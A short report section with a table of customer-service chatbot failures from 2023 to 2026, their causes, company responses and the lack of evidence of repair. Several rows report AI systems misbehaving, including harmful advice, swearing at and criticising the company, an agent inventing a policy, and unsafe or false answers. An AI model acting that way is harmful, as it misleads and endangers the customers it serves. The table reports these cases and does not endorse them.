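### Causes, responses and evidence

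| Case | Cause | Response | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEDA's Tessa, 2023 | Harmful advice | Withdrew the chatbot | None for a repaired version |
| DPD, 2024 | An update let the chatbot swear and criticise the company | Took the chatbot down | No published error rate |
| Cursor, 2025 | The agent invented a policy | Apology, refund, labels on AI replies | None that answers became more accurate |
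| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | The bank misjudged how many staff it needed | Kept 45 roles and apologised | Staff kept the option to stay, but no published waiting times |
| Klarna, 2024–2026 | Too much weight on cost, by its own account | Kept the assistant and recruited more people | Company figures on speed and repeat issues, mostly from before the new hiring could take effect |
| Woolworths and Bunnings, 2026 | Irrelevant, inaccurate or unsafe answers | Adjusted the systems and tightened safeguards | No published test |
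| Meta, 2026 | Software failed to block unauthorised password resets | Disabled the tool, secured accounts, promised a repair | No published outside test of the repair |
| Who Gives A Crap, 2026 | The agent confirmed a mistake in the company's email | Switched the agent off and corrected the cause | The false answers stopped, but only because the agent did |
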